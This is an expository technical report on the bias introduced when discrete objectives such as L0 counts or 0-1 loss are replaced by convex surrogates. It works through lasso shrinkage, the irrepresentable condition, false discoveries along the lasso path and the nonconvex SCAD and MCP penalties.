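# Bias from replacing discrete training objectives with convex surrogates

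## Discrete objectives and the convex functions that replace them

Fitting a model to data means choosing the parameters that make some number as small as possible. Often the number people care about is a count, such as how many variables the model uses, how many cases it gets wrong, or how many applicants from one group it accepts. This is called a discrete objective. It changes in jumps, which makes it hard to minimize, so practitioners usually minimize a convex surrogate instead, a bowl-shaped function whose lowest point an algorithm can find efficiently. *Fundamental Novel Consistency Theory* (Zhong, 2025) explains that people usually make this replacement because the original objective is too hard to compute with or lacks the smoothness that optimization algorithms need. The replacement is also called convex relaxation, and *A First Course in Sparse Optimization* (Lu, 2026) credits it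 with turning "intractable problems into solvable ones".

Minimizing the surrogate does not necessarily minimize the count, and the two solutions often differ in a predictable direction. This happens in regression and classification, fairness rules for automated decisions, tools for inspecting neural networks, and the training of language models on human preferences.

### Penalty, loss and constraint

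The substitution can happen in three places. One is a penalty, a term added to the training objective to steer the fit towards simple models. Linear regression predicts an outcome as a weighted sum of variables, with weights called coefficients, $\beta_1, \dots, \beta_p$. An L0 penalty adds a fixed amount for each nonzero coefficient, whatever its size. An L1 penalty adds an amount proportional to $\sum_j |\beta_j|$, and least-squares regression with this penalty is called the lasso.

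Another is the loss, which measures how badly the model does on each example. A classifier computes a score $f(x)$ and predicts the label, $+1$ or $-1$, from the sign of the score. If $y$ is the true label, the margin $m = y f(x)$ is positive when the prediction is right. The 0-1 loss is one for a wrong prediction and zero for a right one, so its average is the error rate. Support vector machines instead minimize the hinge loss $\max(0, 1-m)$, and logistic regression minimizes the logistic loss $\log(1+e^{-m})$.

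The last is a constraint, a limit the model must satisfy while training minimizes something else. *Optimization with Non-Differentiable Constraints* (Cotter, Jiang and colleagues, 2018) gives the example of a classifier that must assign the positive label to at least 80% of cases. That rate is an average of yes-or-no decisions. A relaxed version might set a minimum average score instead, but a classifier can meet that minimum and still violate the original constraint.

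These replacements are closely related. Stanford University's lecture notes *ℓ1-Norm Methods for Convex-Cardinality Problems* write the search for the linear classifier with the fewest errors as a problem about counting nonzeros. Each example has a slack $t_i$, the amount by which its margin falls short of 1, and the goal is to minimize the number of nonzero slacks. Choosing 1 loses no generality, because rescaling a linear classifier can lift every correct margin above 1. The number of nonzero slacks is then replaced with their sum, exactly as the lasso does with coefficients. The smallest slack that example $i$ can have is $\max(0, 1-m_i)$, which is the hinge loss. The notes treat the number of violated inequalities in the same way.

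### Why counts are hard to minimize

A regression with 30 candidate variables has $2^{30} = 1{,}073{,}741{,}824$ possible subsets, because each variable is either in the model or out. Fitting any one subset is easy, but its fit doesn't show which of the others is best. Bertsimas, King and Mazumder (2015), in *Best Subset Selection via a Modern Optimization Lens*, note that standard statistical packages stopped at about 30 variables for this reason. Finding the best subset is NP-hard, which means that no known algorithm solves every instance in time polynomial in its size. Finding the linear classifier with the fewest errors is also NP-hard in general, as Ben-David, Loker and colleagues (2012) recall in *Minimizing The Misclassification Error Rate Using a Surrogate Convex Loss*.

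NP-hardness, though, describes only the worst case. Bertsimas and colleagues used modern integer-programming software to find provably best subsets among hundreds of variables, with thousands of observations, in minutes. For many practical regressions, the discrete problem is now solvable, though computationally demanding.

A different obstacle matters more for neural networks, which are trained by gradient descent. This method repeatedly moves the parameters a small step in the direction that lowers the loss fastest. A count gives no such direction, because its slope is zero everywhere except where the count jumps, and there the slope is undefined. For example, changing a coefficient from 0.50 to 0.49 does not change the number of nonzero coefficients.

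One response is to smooth the jump. *L0-Norm-Based CycleGAN for Unpaired Brain CT-to-MR Synthesis* (2026) describes a network that turns brain CT scans into MR scans, trained with a smoothed L0 loss in which a width $\sigma$ sets how sharp the step is. A smaller $\sigma$ approximates the count better, but the steepest slope is $0.787/\sigma$, so the gradients grow without bound as $\sigma$ approaches zero, and the width has to stay well above it. *Constrained Learning with Non-Convex Losses* (2021) similarly replaces the yes-or-no decision inside a rate constraint with a sigmoid, a smooth S-shaped step. Smoothing restores the slope but leaves the function non-convex, so an algorithm that follows the slope downhill can still stop at a minimum that isn't the lowest.

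### What convexity guarantees

A function $f$ is convex if the straight line between any two points on its graph never passes below the graph:

$$f(\alpha u + (1-\alpha)v) \le \alpha f(u) + (1-\alpha) f(v) \quad \text{for } 0 \le \alpha \le 1.$$

Squared error is convex. Davenport and Romberg (2026) point out in *Unconstrained convex optimization* that every norm is convex, and this includes the L1 penalty. The lasso objective is the sum of these two functions, so it is also convex, because sums of convex functions are convex.

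The property matters because every local minimum of a convex function is also a global minimum. To see why, suppose $u$ is a local minimum, so no nearby point has a lower value, but some distant point $v$ does. The straight line from $(u, f(u))$ to $(v, f(v))$ slopes downwards, and the graph between them lies on or below that line. Points arbitrarily close to $u$ then have lower values than $u$, which contradicts the assumption. An algorithm that uses only the local slope can therefore find a global minimum.

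Shalev-Shwartz and Ben-David (2014) prove in *Understanding Machine Learning* that if the slope of a convex function never exceeds $\rho$ and its minimum lies within distance $B$ of the starting point, then averaging the points from $T$ steps of gradient descent, with a suitable step size, gives a value within $B\rho/\sqrt{T}$ of the lowest. Making this bound ten times smaller takes a hundred times as many steps. That can be slow, but it is far less work than checking a billion subsets.

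### From L0 to L1

Why the sum of absolute values, out of all the convex functions one might pick? For a single coefficient $x$, the L0 function is 0 at $x=0$ and 1 everywhere else. Let $g$ be any convex function that stays at or below it on the interval from $-1$ to $1$. Then $g(0) \le 0$, $g(1) \le 1$ and $g(-1) \le 1$. A positive $x$ in the interval is a mixture of 0 and 1, with weight $x$ on the 1, so convexity gives

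$$g(x) \le (1-x)\,g(0) + x\,g(1) \le x.$$

The same argument on the negative side gives $g(x) \le -x$, so no convex function below L0 can exceed $|x|$. Since $|x|$ is itself convex and below L0, it is the largest such function, which is called the convex envelope of L0 on that interval. With several coefficients, the same argument applies to each coordinate, and the envelope is $\sum_j |x_j|$.

The envelope depends on the interval. If coefficients may range from $-R$ to $R$, the envelope is $|x|/R$, which flattens towards zero as $R$ grows. On the whole line, the largest convex function below L0 is the constant 0. Jojic, Saria and Koller, in *Convex envelopes of complexity controlling penalties*, observe that changing the interval amounts to rescaling the weight on the penalty, so in practice users tune that weight instead of choosing an interval.

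Replacing L0 with L1 makes the penalty depend on the size of each nonzero coefficient. The two functions agree only at $-1$, 0 and 1. L0 penalizes coefficients of 0.01 and 100 equally, whereas L1 penalizes the larger one ten thousand times as much. A fit with an L1 penalty can therefore lower its total objective by making a large coefficient smaller, even when the coefficient reflects a real effect. This is why the lasso shrinks estimates towards zero. Bertsimas and colleagues note that best subset selection brings a variable in without any shrinkage.

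Sometimes a convex surrogate loses the effect of the discrete objective entirely. Jojic and colleagues consider a list of probabilities, which must be non-negative and add up to one. The L0 penalty counts the nonzero entries, so it favors lists that have few of them. The L1 penalty equals one for every list of probabilities, so adding it to the objective doesn't change which list is optimal.

They also point out that the convex envelope of the entire objective, squared error and L0 penalty together, has the same minimum value as the original problem. But computing that envelope is as hard as searching the subsets. The lasso relaxes only the penalty and then adds the squared error, which takes little computation but causes the distortion.

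For losses, the usual surrogate is an upper bound on the number of errors rather than a lower bound. Shalev-Shwartz and Ben-David require this of a surrogate loss, since a small hinge loss then guarantees a small error rate. If scores can take any value, no convex lower bound is useful, because the 0-1 loss never exceeds one and a convex function that is bounded above on the whole real line must be constant.

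### Systematic bias

If a model were refitted to many fresh samples of the same size and the results averaged, the sampling noise in the individual estimates would cancel. Systematic bias is the error that would remain. For a coefficient, it is $\mathbb{E}[\hat\beta] - \beta$, the average estimate minus the true value. *A Selective Overview of Variable Selection in High Dimensional Feature Space* (Fan and Lv, 2009) lists near-unbiasedness, especially for large true coefficients, among the properties a good penalty should have. In this report, "bias" has this statistical meaning and does not mean prejudice, even where the subject is the fair treatment of social groups.

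A larger sample reduces the scatter but only sometimes reduces the bias. An analyst can reduce the lasso's bias by lowering its penalty as data accumulate, but a constraint on the wrong average stays wrong at any sample size.

Optimizer failure is a separate problem, in which the algorithm stops before reaching the surrogate's minimum. A longer run or a better algorithm fixes it. An example in the Stanford University notes isolates the surrogate's effect. The task is to find a list of 50 numbers that satisfies 100 linear inequalities with as few nonzeros as possible. With no sample, there is no sampling noise, and because the L1 version is convex, a standard solver can minimize it reliably. The L1 solution has 44 nonzeros, while an exhaustive method found that 32 suffice, so the surrogate alone accounts for the extra 12.

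Classification theory makes the same separation. Bartlett, Jordan and McAuliffe, in *Convexity, Classification, and Risk Bounds* (2006), count three sources of error: a finite sample, a limited hypothesis class (the set of functions that the model is able to represent), and the use of a surrogate. To isolate the surrogate's share they suppose unlimited data and a class containing every function, a setting in which the losses they call calibrated do no harm. With a limited class, *Understanding Machine Learning* bounds the error rate of the learned classifier by

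$$\min_{h} L_{0\text{-}1}(h) + \Big(\min_{h} L_{\text{hinge}}(h) - \min_{h} L_{0\text{-}1}(h)\Big) + \varepsilon,$$

where $L$ is the average loss over the population, $h$ ranges over the class and $\varepsilon$ covers the finite sample. The book calls the middle term "optimization error", which is a slightly unfortunate name, because a flawless optimizer incurs it in full.

### Neural networks: convex in the output only

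All the guarantees above require the objective to be convex in the trained parameters. Hinge and logistic loss are convex in the score, so they are also convex in the parameters if the score is linear in the parameters. Ben-David and colleagues call linear prediction with a convex loss "essentially the only situation" that gives a convex problem.

Even a network with two weights can have a logistic loss that is not convex in those weights. Let the score be $w_1 w_2$, two weights applied in sequence to an input of 1, and let the correct label be $+1$. At $(2,2)$ and $(-2,-2)$, the score is 4 and the loss is about 0.02. Halfway between them, at $(0,0)$, the score is 0 and the loss is about 0.69. This is above the line joining the two endpoints, which convexity rules out. The gradient at $(0,0)$ is also zero, so gradient descent that starts there never moves.

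In 2006 Bartlett and colleagues wrote that convex methods had largely displaced neural networks. The field has since returned to neural networks and lost the guarantee that convexity gives the optimizer, but the surrogate still sets the target for training. For an input whose label is positive 70% of the time, any positive score is equally good under the 0-1 loss. Under the exponential loss $e^{-m}$, Bartlett and colleagues derive a single best score, $\tfrac12 \log(0.7/0.3)$, or about 0.42. Training with that loss pushes a network's score on that input towards 0.42, whatever its architecture. If the network lacks the capacity to hit all such targets at once, the loss determines which ones it misses.

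### Relaxation error and proxy error

The count often differs from what people want, although we have treated the two as the same so far. Suppose a hospital wants to identify patients who will come to harm after discharge. Its records show which patients were readmitted within 30 days, so it trains a classifier to predict readmission, using the logistic loss. The logistic loss stands in for the number of mistakes about readmission, and the error this causes is called relaxation error. Readmission in turn stands in for harm, which causes proxy error.

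To write this down, let $J$ measure the harm that goes undetected. Let $h_s$ be the classifier that minimizes the surrogate, $h_m$ the one that makes the fewest mistakes about readmission, and $h^*$ the one that minimizes $J$ itself. Then

$$J(h_s) - J(h^*) = \underbrace{J(h_s) - J(h_m)}_{\text{relaxation error}} + \underbrace{J(h_m) - J(h^*)}_{\text{proxy error}}.$$

The proxy error can never be negative, because $h^*$ is by definition the best available classifier, but the relaxation error can be. If the measured count is a poor guide to harm, a classifier that minimizes it less well may cause less harm, so removing the relaxation does not necessarily help.

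The theory of surrogates deals almost entirely with relaxation error. *Beyond Surrogates* (2026) describes the central question as whether minimizing a surrogate loss also minimizes the target metric, taking the metric as given. On small problems, the effect of the relaxation can be measured by solving the discrete problem exactly and comparing the answers. Exact solutions can't measure proxy error. Even if the hospital could find the classifier that makes the fewest possible mistakes about readmission, its records would still count a patient who died at home in the first week as a success.

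## The lasso: how an absolute-value penalty shrinks true effects

When the variables in a regression are uncorrelated, the lasso has a short exact solution, and the distortion can be read off it. Suppose there are $n$ observations of an outcome $y$ and of $p$ variables, which form the columns $x_1, \dots, x_p$ of a matrix $X$. Each variable is scaled to have mean zero and mean square one. The lasso chooses the coefficients $b$ that minimize

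$$\frac{1}{2n}\lVert y - Xb\rVert^2 + \lambda \sum_{j=1}^{p} |b_j|,$$

where $\lambda \ge 0$ sets the weight of the penalty.

### Soft thresholding

Let the variables be uncorrelated in the sample, which statisticians call an orthonormal design. The unpenalized least-squares estimate of coefficient $j$ is then $z_j = x_j^\top y/n$, and the objective splits into a separate problem for each coefficient:

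$$\min_b \; \tfrac12 (z-b)^2 + \lambda |b|.$$

For positive $b$ the slope of this function is $b - z + \lambda$, which is zero at $b = z - \lambda$. That point is positive only if $z > \lambda$. By the same argument on the other side, the minimum is at $z + \lambda$ if $z < -\lambda$. If $z$ lies between $-\lambda$ and $\lambda$, the function rises in both directions from zero, so the minimum is at zero. The three cases combine into

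$$\hat\beta = \operatorname{sign}(z)\,\max(|z| - \lambda,\, 0).$$

Leng, Lin and Wahba (2006) point out in *A Note on the Lasso and Related Procedures in Model Selection* that this rule is soft thresholding, which Donoho and Johnstone had applied to wavelet coefficients.

With $\lambda = 1$, an estimate of 5 becomes 4 and an estimate of 0.8 becomes 0. Keeping the first estimate at 5 would fit the data perfectly but carry a penalty of 5. Moving it to 4 adds 0.5 to the squared-error term and reduces the penalty by 1, so the total falls from 5 to 4.5.

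An L0 penalty of 0.5 per nonzero coefficient would select the same variables. It would drop the 0.8, because keeping it reduces the squared error term by only 0.32, but it would leave the 5 unchanged. So when the variables are uncorrelated, the relaxation changes the sizes of the selected coefficients but need not change which variables are selected.

### The size of the bias

Fan and Lv note in their review that when a true effect is well above $\lambda$, the average lasso estimate is too small by almost exactly $\lambda$. When the true effect is zero, the estimate is unbiased because positive and negative errors are equally likely. Large coefficients all shrink by the same amount, so the smaller ones among them shrink by a larger proportion. With $\lambda = 1$, estimates of 5 and 2 become 4 and 1, which raises the ratio between them from 2.5 to 4.

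No convex penalty that sets estimates below $\lambda$ to zero shrinks large coefficients less than the L1 penalty does. To set those estimates to zero, a penalty must rise from zero with a slope of at least $\lambda$. The slope of a convex function never decreases as the coefficient grows, so the slope at a large coefficient is also at least $\lambda$, and the coefficient shrinks by at least that much. The L1 penalty has a constant slope of $\lambda$, so it shrinks large coefficients by this minimum. Zhang (2010), in *Nearly unbiased variable selection under minimax concave penalty*, observes that a penalty cannot be convex if it selects variables and does not shrink large coefficients. SCAD and MCP are therefore nonconvex.

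Correlation between the selected variables changes the amount of shrinkage. Let $S$ be the set of selected variables, $C_S$ their correlation matrix and $s$ the vector of their coefficients' signs. The lasso estimate on $S$ equals the least-squares fit on $S$ minus $\lambda C_S^{-1} s$. If two variables have correlation 0.5 and coefficients of the same sign, each coefficient shrinks by about $0.67\lambda$. If the signs are opposite, each shrinks by $2\lambda$, because the two effects partly cancel in the predictions, so shrinking both worsens the fit less.

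### Why the bias fades slowly

An analyst with more data can use a smaller $\lambda$, but there is a limit to how small. Let $\sigma$ be the standard deviation of the noise. In an orthonormal design, the least-squares estimate for an irrelevant variable is pure noise with a standard error of $\sigma/\sqrt{n}$. The largest of $p$ such estimates is typically about

$$\sigma\sqrt{\frac{2\log p}{n}},$$

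so $\lambda$ must be about this large to keep all of them out. For 1000 variables, that is 3.7 standard errors. Both the penalty and the standard error fall in proportion to $1/\sqrt{n}$, so the bias on a large effect stays at 3.7 standard errors at any sample size. Halving it takes four times as many observations.

One of Zhang's simulations has 300 observations, 200 variables and true effects equal to half the noise standard deviation. The formula gives $\lambda = 0.188\sigma$, which would remove 38% of each effect if the variables were uncorrelated.

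The problem remains even when the number of variables is fixed. If $\lambda$ is two standard errors, each irrelevant variable enters the model with a probability of about 5%, whether there are a hundred observations or a million. To push that probability to zero, $\lambda$ must grow relative to the standard error. Zhao and Yu (2006), in *On Model Selection Consistency of Lasso*, therefore prove their main result for penalties that fall to zero more slowly than $1/\sqrt{n}$. The bias also falls to zero, but it grows relative to the sampling noise.

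*The noise barrier and the large signal bias of the Lasso* (Bellec, 2018) shows that the same tension exists for correlated variables. The paper derives two lower bounds on the lasso's prediction error. The "noise barrier" measures how much noise the penalty fails to suppress, and it never rises as $\lambda$ increases. The "large signal bias" applies when the true effects are strong, and it grows in proportion to $\lambda$. Both bounds still hold when $\lambda$ is chosen from the data, and similar ones hold for other convex penalties.

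### Why cross-validation keeps extra variables

Most analysts choose $\lambda$ by cross-validation. They fit the lasso to part of the data at many values of $\lambda$, measure the prediction error on the part left out, repeat this with other splits, and keep the value with the lowest average error. This tends to give a smaller $\lambda$ than variable selection needs, because a smaller $\lambda$ reduces the bias in the estimate of every true effect at once. It also lets in irrelevant variables, but these do little harm to the predictions because their coefficients are shrunk too.

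The size of this effect is easy to calculate for an orthonormal design, where the coefficient error determines the prediction error. The table assumes 1000 variables, 20 of which have effects too large for any reasonable threshold to miss. It gives thresholds in standard errors and the expected total squared error of the coefficients in squared standard errors.

| Rule | Threshold | Expected squared error | Expected irrelevant variables |
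|---|---|---|---|
| Lasso, $\lambda$ set to keep noise out | 3.72 | 296 | 0.2 |
| Lasso, $\lambda$ set for the lowest error | 1.72 | 104 | 84 |
| L0 penalty with the first rule's threshold | 3.72 | 23 | 0.2 |

The lasso with the best predictions selects about 104 variables, 84 of which are irrelevant. Unlike the lasso, the L0 penalty can exclude irrelevant variables without shrinking the large effects.

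Fan and Lv say this is why lasso models chosen by data-driven rules contain so many false positives. Hagiwara (2018), in *On an improvement of LASSO by scaling*, attributes the conflict to using one parameter to set both the threshold and the amount of shrinkage. The bias is largest when the model is sparse, so cross-validation can fail to choose a sparse model that has the right variables. When there were 20 true effects in Zhang's simulation with correlated variables, the lasso selected exactly the right variables most often at $\lambda = 0.257\sigma$, but the error of its coefficients was lowest at $0.060\sigma$.

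Leng and colleagues prove that more data does not help the lasso select the right model when $\lambda$ is chosen for prediction accuracy. Suppose that only one of $d$ orthonormal variables matters, that its effect is positive, and that an oracle picks the $\lambda$ with the lowest true prediction error for the data at hand. If noise has raised the estimate for the relevant variable, a $\lambda$ equal to that increase cancels the error. The resulting model is correct only if this $\lambda$ also removes every irrelevant variable. So the noise in the relevant estimate has to be positive, which has probability $1/2$, and the largest of the $d$ noise terms in absolute value, which has probability $1/d$. The lasso therefore selects the right model with probability $1/(2d)$, however strong the effect and however large the sample.

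For two variables that is 25%. In simulations with 40 to 4000 observations and correlations of up to 0.9, Leng and colleagues found the right model in 16% to 27% of runs, and larger samples did not improve the rate. The same fits had about half the squared error of least squares, so the tuning had achieved its purpose of reducing error.

With many variables the result is worse. Meinshausen and Bühlmann (2006), in *High-dimensional graphs and variable selection with the Lasso*, give an example in which the prediction-optimal penalty selects the wrong set with probability tending to one. They also show that a larger penalty can recover the right set. *Leave-one-out cross-validation is risk consistent for lasso* (2012) proves that cross-validated predictions eventually match those of the best $\lambda$, but does not settle whether the selected variables could also be right. Lyu, Tai and colleagues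 (2023), in *Inconsistency of cross-validation for structure learning in Gaussian graphical models*, answer this for linear models with normally distributed variables by proving that the cross-validated $\lambda$ converges to the prediction-optimal one, which usually selects the wrong set when the number of true variables is small compared with $\log p$.

Analysts who want to select the right variables can tune the lasso for that instead of for prediction. In simulations by Lyu and colleagues, the extended BIC, which explicitly penalizes model size, performed well, especially with many variables. *High-dimensional regression in practice* (2018) found that standard cross-validation often gave overly large lasso models. It also describes a version of cross-validation by Lim and Yu that scores the stability of the estimates, which admits far fewer false variables but loses slightly more true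 ones. Luo, Fithian and Lei (2024), in *Estimating the False Discovery Rate of Variable Selection*, keep the cross-validation curve but plot beside it an estimate of the share of selected variables that are false, so that an analyst can see how much that share rises as prediction improves.

### How shrinkage brings in irrelevant variables

In the cases so far, a large enough $\lambda$ keeps the irrelevant variables out. But when variables are correlated, there may be no $\lambda$ that selects the right set, even without noise.

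The reason lies in what shrinkage leaves behind. Let $r = y - X\hat\beta$ be the residual, the part of the outcome that the fit does not explain. In a least-squares fit, every variable in the model has zero covariance with the residual. In a lasso fit, the conditions for a minimum are

$$\frac{x_j^\top r}{n} = \lambda\,\operatorname{sign}(\hat\beta_j) \;\text{ if } \hat\beta_j \neq 0, \qquad \left|\frac{x_j^\top r}{n}\right| \le \lambda \;\text{ if } \hat\beta_j = 0.$$

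Each selected variable still has a covariance of $\lambda$ with the residual, because the penalty leaves that much of its effect unfitted. A variable can stay out of the model only if its covariance with the residual is no larger than $\lambda$.

Now consider four uncorrelated variables that each have a true effect of 5, and a fifth variable that has no effect but has a correlation of 0.3 with each of the others. There is no noise, so $y = 5(x_1 + x_2 + x_3 + x_4)$. If the lasso selected only the four true variables, it would shrink each coefficient to $5 - \lambda$ and leave the residual

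$$r = \lambda(x_1 + x_2 + x_3 + x_4).$$

The covariance of the fifth variable with this residual is $4 \times 0.3 \times \lambda = 1.2\lambda$. This exceeds the entry threshold of $\lambda$, so the fifth variable enters the model. Lowering $\lambda$ doesn't keep it out, because the covariance and the threshold shrink in proportion.

One unit of the fifth variable can replace 0.3 units of each of the four true variables, or 1.2 units in total, so the substitution lowers the L1 penalty. Solving the conditions with all five variables in the model gives the irrelevant one a coefficient of $0.31\lambda$ and shrinks the true ones by $1.09\lambda$ instead of $\lambda$. At $\lambda = 1$, the true coefficients are about 3.91 and the irrelevant one is about 0.31.

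The irrelevant variable is also the first to enter the model. As $\lambda$ decreases from a high value, the lasso starts with the variable whose covariance with the outcome is largest. That covariance is 5 for each true variable and $4 \times 0.3 \times 5 = 6$ for the irrelevant one, which then stays in the model at every smaller positive $\lambda$. Because no other set of four variables fits perfectly, an L0 penalty with a small enough weight would select exactly the four true ones, so the false selection is entirely relaxation error.

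### The irrepresentable condition

The example violates what Zhao and Yu call the irrepresentable condition. To check it, regress an irrelevant variable on the true variables, multiply each resulting coefficient by the sign of that variable's true effect, and add them up. The absolute value of the sum must be below one for every irrelevant variable. If $C_{11}$ holds the correlations among the true variables and $C_{21}$ those between the irrelevant and the true ones, the condition is

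$$\left| C_{21} C_{11}^{-1} \operatorname{sign}(\beta_{1}) \right| < 1$$

in every entry, where $\beta_1$ contains the nonzero effects. In the example the sum is 1.2. With correlations of 0.2 it would be 0.8, and the fifth variable could stay out. If two of the four effects were negative, the leftover signals would cancel and the sum would be zero.

For a fixed number of variables, Zhao and Yu prove that the condition is sufficient for the lasso to find the right set as the sample grows. It is also almost necessary, even if the analyst can pick the best $\lambda$ for each dataset. They illustrate it with 1000 observations of two relevant variables and an irrelevant third that is two-thirds of each plus a little independent noise. When the true effects were 2 and 3, the sum was $4/3$, and the lasso selected the irrelevant variable first and never dropped it. When the effects were $-2$ and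 3, the sum was zero, and a suitable $\lambda$ gave the right model.

It is hard to know how often real data meet the condition, because checking it requires knowing the true variables. With $q$ true variables, it always holds if every correlation is safely below $1/(2q-1)$, which is 0.14 for four true variables and 0.026 for twenty. It also holds when the correlation between variables $i$ and $j$ is $\rho^{|i-j|}$ for some $\rho$ between 0 and 1. Simulations often use this pattern, which may make the lasso look more reliable than it is. When Zhao and Yu drew random correlation matrices, the condition held in 83% of draws with 4 true variables out of 32, in 22% with 8 out of 32, and in fewer than 1% with 32 out of 128.

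Zhao and Yu attribute the failure to the lasso shrinking the true coefficients too heavily, so that correlated variables enter the model to compensate. Keys, Chen and Lange (2017), in *Iterative Hard Thresholding for Model Selection in Genome-Wide Association Studies*, describe the same mechanism in the search for genetic variants behind a trait, where each false lead can mean an expensive laboratory study. They don't regard shrinkage as a problem in itself, since an analyst can refit the selected variables without a penalty, but by then the false variables are already in the model.

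### False discoveries among independent variables

Su, Bogdan and Candès (2015), in *False Discoveries Occur Early on the Lasso Path*, tested whether correlation between variables is the cause by simulating data without it. They generated 1010 observations of 1000 independent, normally distributed variables. The first 200 had a true effect of 4, the other 800 had none, and the noise had a standard deviation of 1. This is an easy problem, because ranking the variables by the size of their least-squares estimates almost certainly puts the 200 true ones on top.

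The lasso did much worse. Su and colleagues followed its path, the sequence of models it produces as $\lambda$ falls, in 100 simulated datasets. On average, the first false variable entered after about 32 of the 200 true ones, or 16%. In every run, it entered before 44% of the true variables had been found. Between 22 and 54 false variables had entered before the last true one did. On average, 15% of the selected variables were false at that point.

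The leftover signal explains this too. Variables that are independent in the population still have small correlations in a sample, here typically about 0.03, positive or negative. Suppose all 200 true variables are in the model and each leaves about $\lambda$ of its effect in the residual. An irrelevant variable's overlap with the residual is then the sum of 200 small terms with random signs. These mostly cancel, but the sum still has a standard deviation of about $\lambda\sqrt{200/1010} = 0.44\lambda$. Chance correlations among the true variables raise this to about $0.50\lambda$. The entry threshold $\lambda$ is therefore about two standard deviations from zero, and about 4.4% of the 800 irrelevant variables, or 35, should pass it. The model would then contain 35 false variables out of 235, or 15%, which is the proportion Su and colleagues observed.

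The part of the true effects that the lasso leaves in the residual is called "shrinkage noise". Stronger effects and cleaner measurements would not remove the problem, because the calculation doesn't involve the size of the effects or the real noise. The problem is worse early on the path, because most of the true variables still have coefficients of zero and their entire effects are in the residual.

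### The trade-off theorem

Su and colleagues turn this observation into a theorem about two quantities. The true positive proportion (TPP) is the share of the true variables that the lasso has selected, and the false discovery proportion (FDP) is the share of the selected variables that are false. The theorem concerns a sequence of ever larger problems with independent normal variables, in which $n/p$ approaches a constant $\delta$. Each variable has a nonzero effect with a fixed probability $\epsilon$, so the number of true variables grows in proportion to $p$. Su and colleagues call this assumption linear sparsity.

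Under these conditions there is a strictly increasing function $q^*$, with $q^*(0) = 0$, such that

$$\text{FDP}(\lambda) \ge q^*\big(\text{TPP}(\lambda)\big) - \eta$$

for any small $\eta > 0$, with probability tending to one. The bound holds for all $\lambda$ above any fixed positive value at once, so no method of choosing $\lambda$ from the data can avoid it. It holds with or without noise. It is also the best possible bound, since for any point on the curve there is some mixture of very strong and very weak effects that comes arbitrarily close to it. The function is

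$$q^*(u) = \frac{2(1-\epsilon)\Phi(-t^*)}{2(1-\epsilon)\Phi(-t^*) + \epsilon u},$$

where $\Phi$ is the normal distribution function and $t^*$ solves an equation in $u$, $\delta$ and $\epsilon$. The numerator is the share of all variables that are irrelevant and pass a threshold $t^*$ standard deviations from zero. The denominator adds the true variables found. For the proportions in the simulation, $t^*$ is about 2 when every true variable has been found, and the bound is 15%.

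With fewer observations than variables, the lasso may never find all the true effects. If there are 0.3 observations per variable ($\delta = 0.3$) and 15% of the variables have true effects ($\epsilon = 0.15$), the lasso can find at most about 68% of those effects, even without noise.

This limit is specific to the surrogate. Su and colleagues prove that if there are more observations than true variables and the true effects are all equal, the L0 penalty with a suitable weight brings the false discovery proportion to zero and the true positive proportion to one as the effects grow. The data therefore contain enough information to separate the true variables from the rest, but computing the L0 solution may take exponential time.

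### Why sparser problems can escape

Earlier work had proved that the lasso can recover the true set perfectly with independent normal variables. There is no contradiction, because those proofs let the fraction of relevant variables shrink to zero. With $k$ true variables, the shrinkage noise has a standard deviation of roughly $\lambda\sqrt{k/n}$. The largest value among nearly $p$ irrelevant variables is about $\sqrt{2\log p}$ times that, so it stays below the entry threshold $\lambda$ if

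$$k < \frac{n}{2\log p}.$$

This rough argument gives the same limit as the recovery theorems, which also require the true effects to be large enough. For 1010 observations and 1000 variables, the limit is about 73, far below the 200 true effects in the simulation. When $k$ is a fixed fraction of $p$ and $n$ grows in proportion to $p$, $k$ eventually exceeds the limit, however small the fraction is, because $\log p$ keeps growing.

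A real dataset has one size and isn't part of a sequence, so it isn't obvious which theory applies to it. Su and colleagues simulated a borderline case with 250 observations, 1000 variables and 18 true effects, where the limit is also about 18. Each effect was about 9.3 noise standard deviations. Over 500 runs, an average of 13.4% of the selected variables were false when the last true one entered. Without noise, the lasso recovered the set perfectly in 75% of runs, and the average false share was 1.7%, almost exactly what the trade-off formula gives. In another simulation, with 1000 observations and 1000 variables, when there were very few true variables, they all entered before any false one. As the number of true variables rose past the limit, the first false one entered earlier and earlier.

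These results all count a variable as selected if its coefficient is nonzero. The false variables often have small coefficients, like the $0.31\lambda$ in the five-variable example, so discarding small coefficients can remove many of them. *Empirical Bayes Variable Selection with Lasso Statistics in the AMP Framework* (2026) notes that analysts can improve considerably on plain lasso selection by fixing a suitable $\lambda$ and then keeping only the estimates above a second threshold.

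## SCAD and MCP: penalties that stop growing

Discarding small coefficients after the fit removes many false variables, but the true effects stay shrunken. To avoid the shrinkage, an analyst has to change the penalty. When the variables are uncorrelated, each coefficient $b$ again minimizes $\tfrac12(z-b)^2 + p(|b|)$, where $z$ is the least-squares estimate and $p$ is now any penalty that never decreases with size. At a positive minimum the slope of this function is zero, so

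$$z - b = p'(b).$$

The shrinkage therefore equals the slope of the penalty at the estimate.

As the lasso showed, a penalty that selects variables must have a positive slope as a coefficient's size increases from zero, and if the penalty is convex, that slope can't decrease as the coefficient grows. L1 therefore has the smallest bias of all convex penalties that select variables, as Zhang (2008) notes in *Discussion*. Reducing the bias further requires a slope that decreases, which makes the penalty non-convex.

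### Three requirements

In *Variable Selection via Nonconcave Penalized Likelihood and its Oracle Properties*, Fan and Li (2001) wanted a penalized estimator to have three properties. It should be nearly unbiased when the true coefficient is large, set small estimates to zero (sparsity), and change continuously with the data, so that a slightly different sample doesn't make an estimate jump.

Fan and Lv give a condition on the penalty's slope $p'(t)$ for each requirement. The quantity $t + p'(t)$ is the value of $z$ that produces an estimate of $t$. If its minimum is positive, any $z$ below that minimum gives an estimate of zero, so the estimator is sparse. If $p'(t) = 0$ for large $t$, the penalty does not shrink large estimates. If the minimum of $t + p'(t)$ is at $t = 0$, estimates grow gradually from zero instead of jumping to a larger value, so the estimator is continuous.

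The L0 penalty gives sparse estimates and doesn't shrink large ones, but the estimates are not continuous in the data. With a penalty of 0.5 per nonzero coefficient, an estimate of 0.99 becomes 0 and an estimate of 1.01 stays at 1.01. Statisticians call this rule hard thresholding. Fan and Lv point out that every penalty proportional to $|b|^q$ fails at least one of these three requirements. It causes jumps if $q<1$, biases large estimates if $q=1$, and sets no coefficients to zero if $q>1$.

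### The two penalties

Fan and Li proposed SCAD, short for smoothly clipped absolute deviation. Its slope is the same as that of L1 up to $\lambda$ and then falls in a straight line to zero:

$$p'_{\text{SCAD}}(t) = \begin{cases} \lambda & t \le \lambda \\ (a\lambda - t)/(a-1) & \lambda < t \le a\lambda \\ 0 & t > a\lambda. \end{cases}$$

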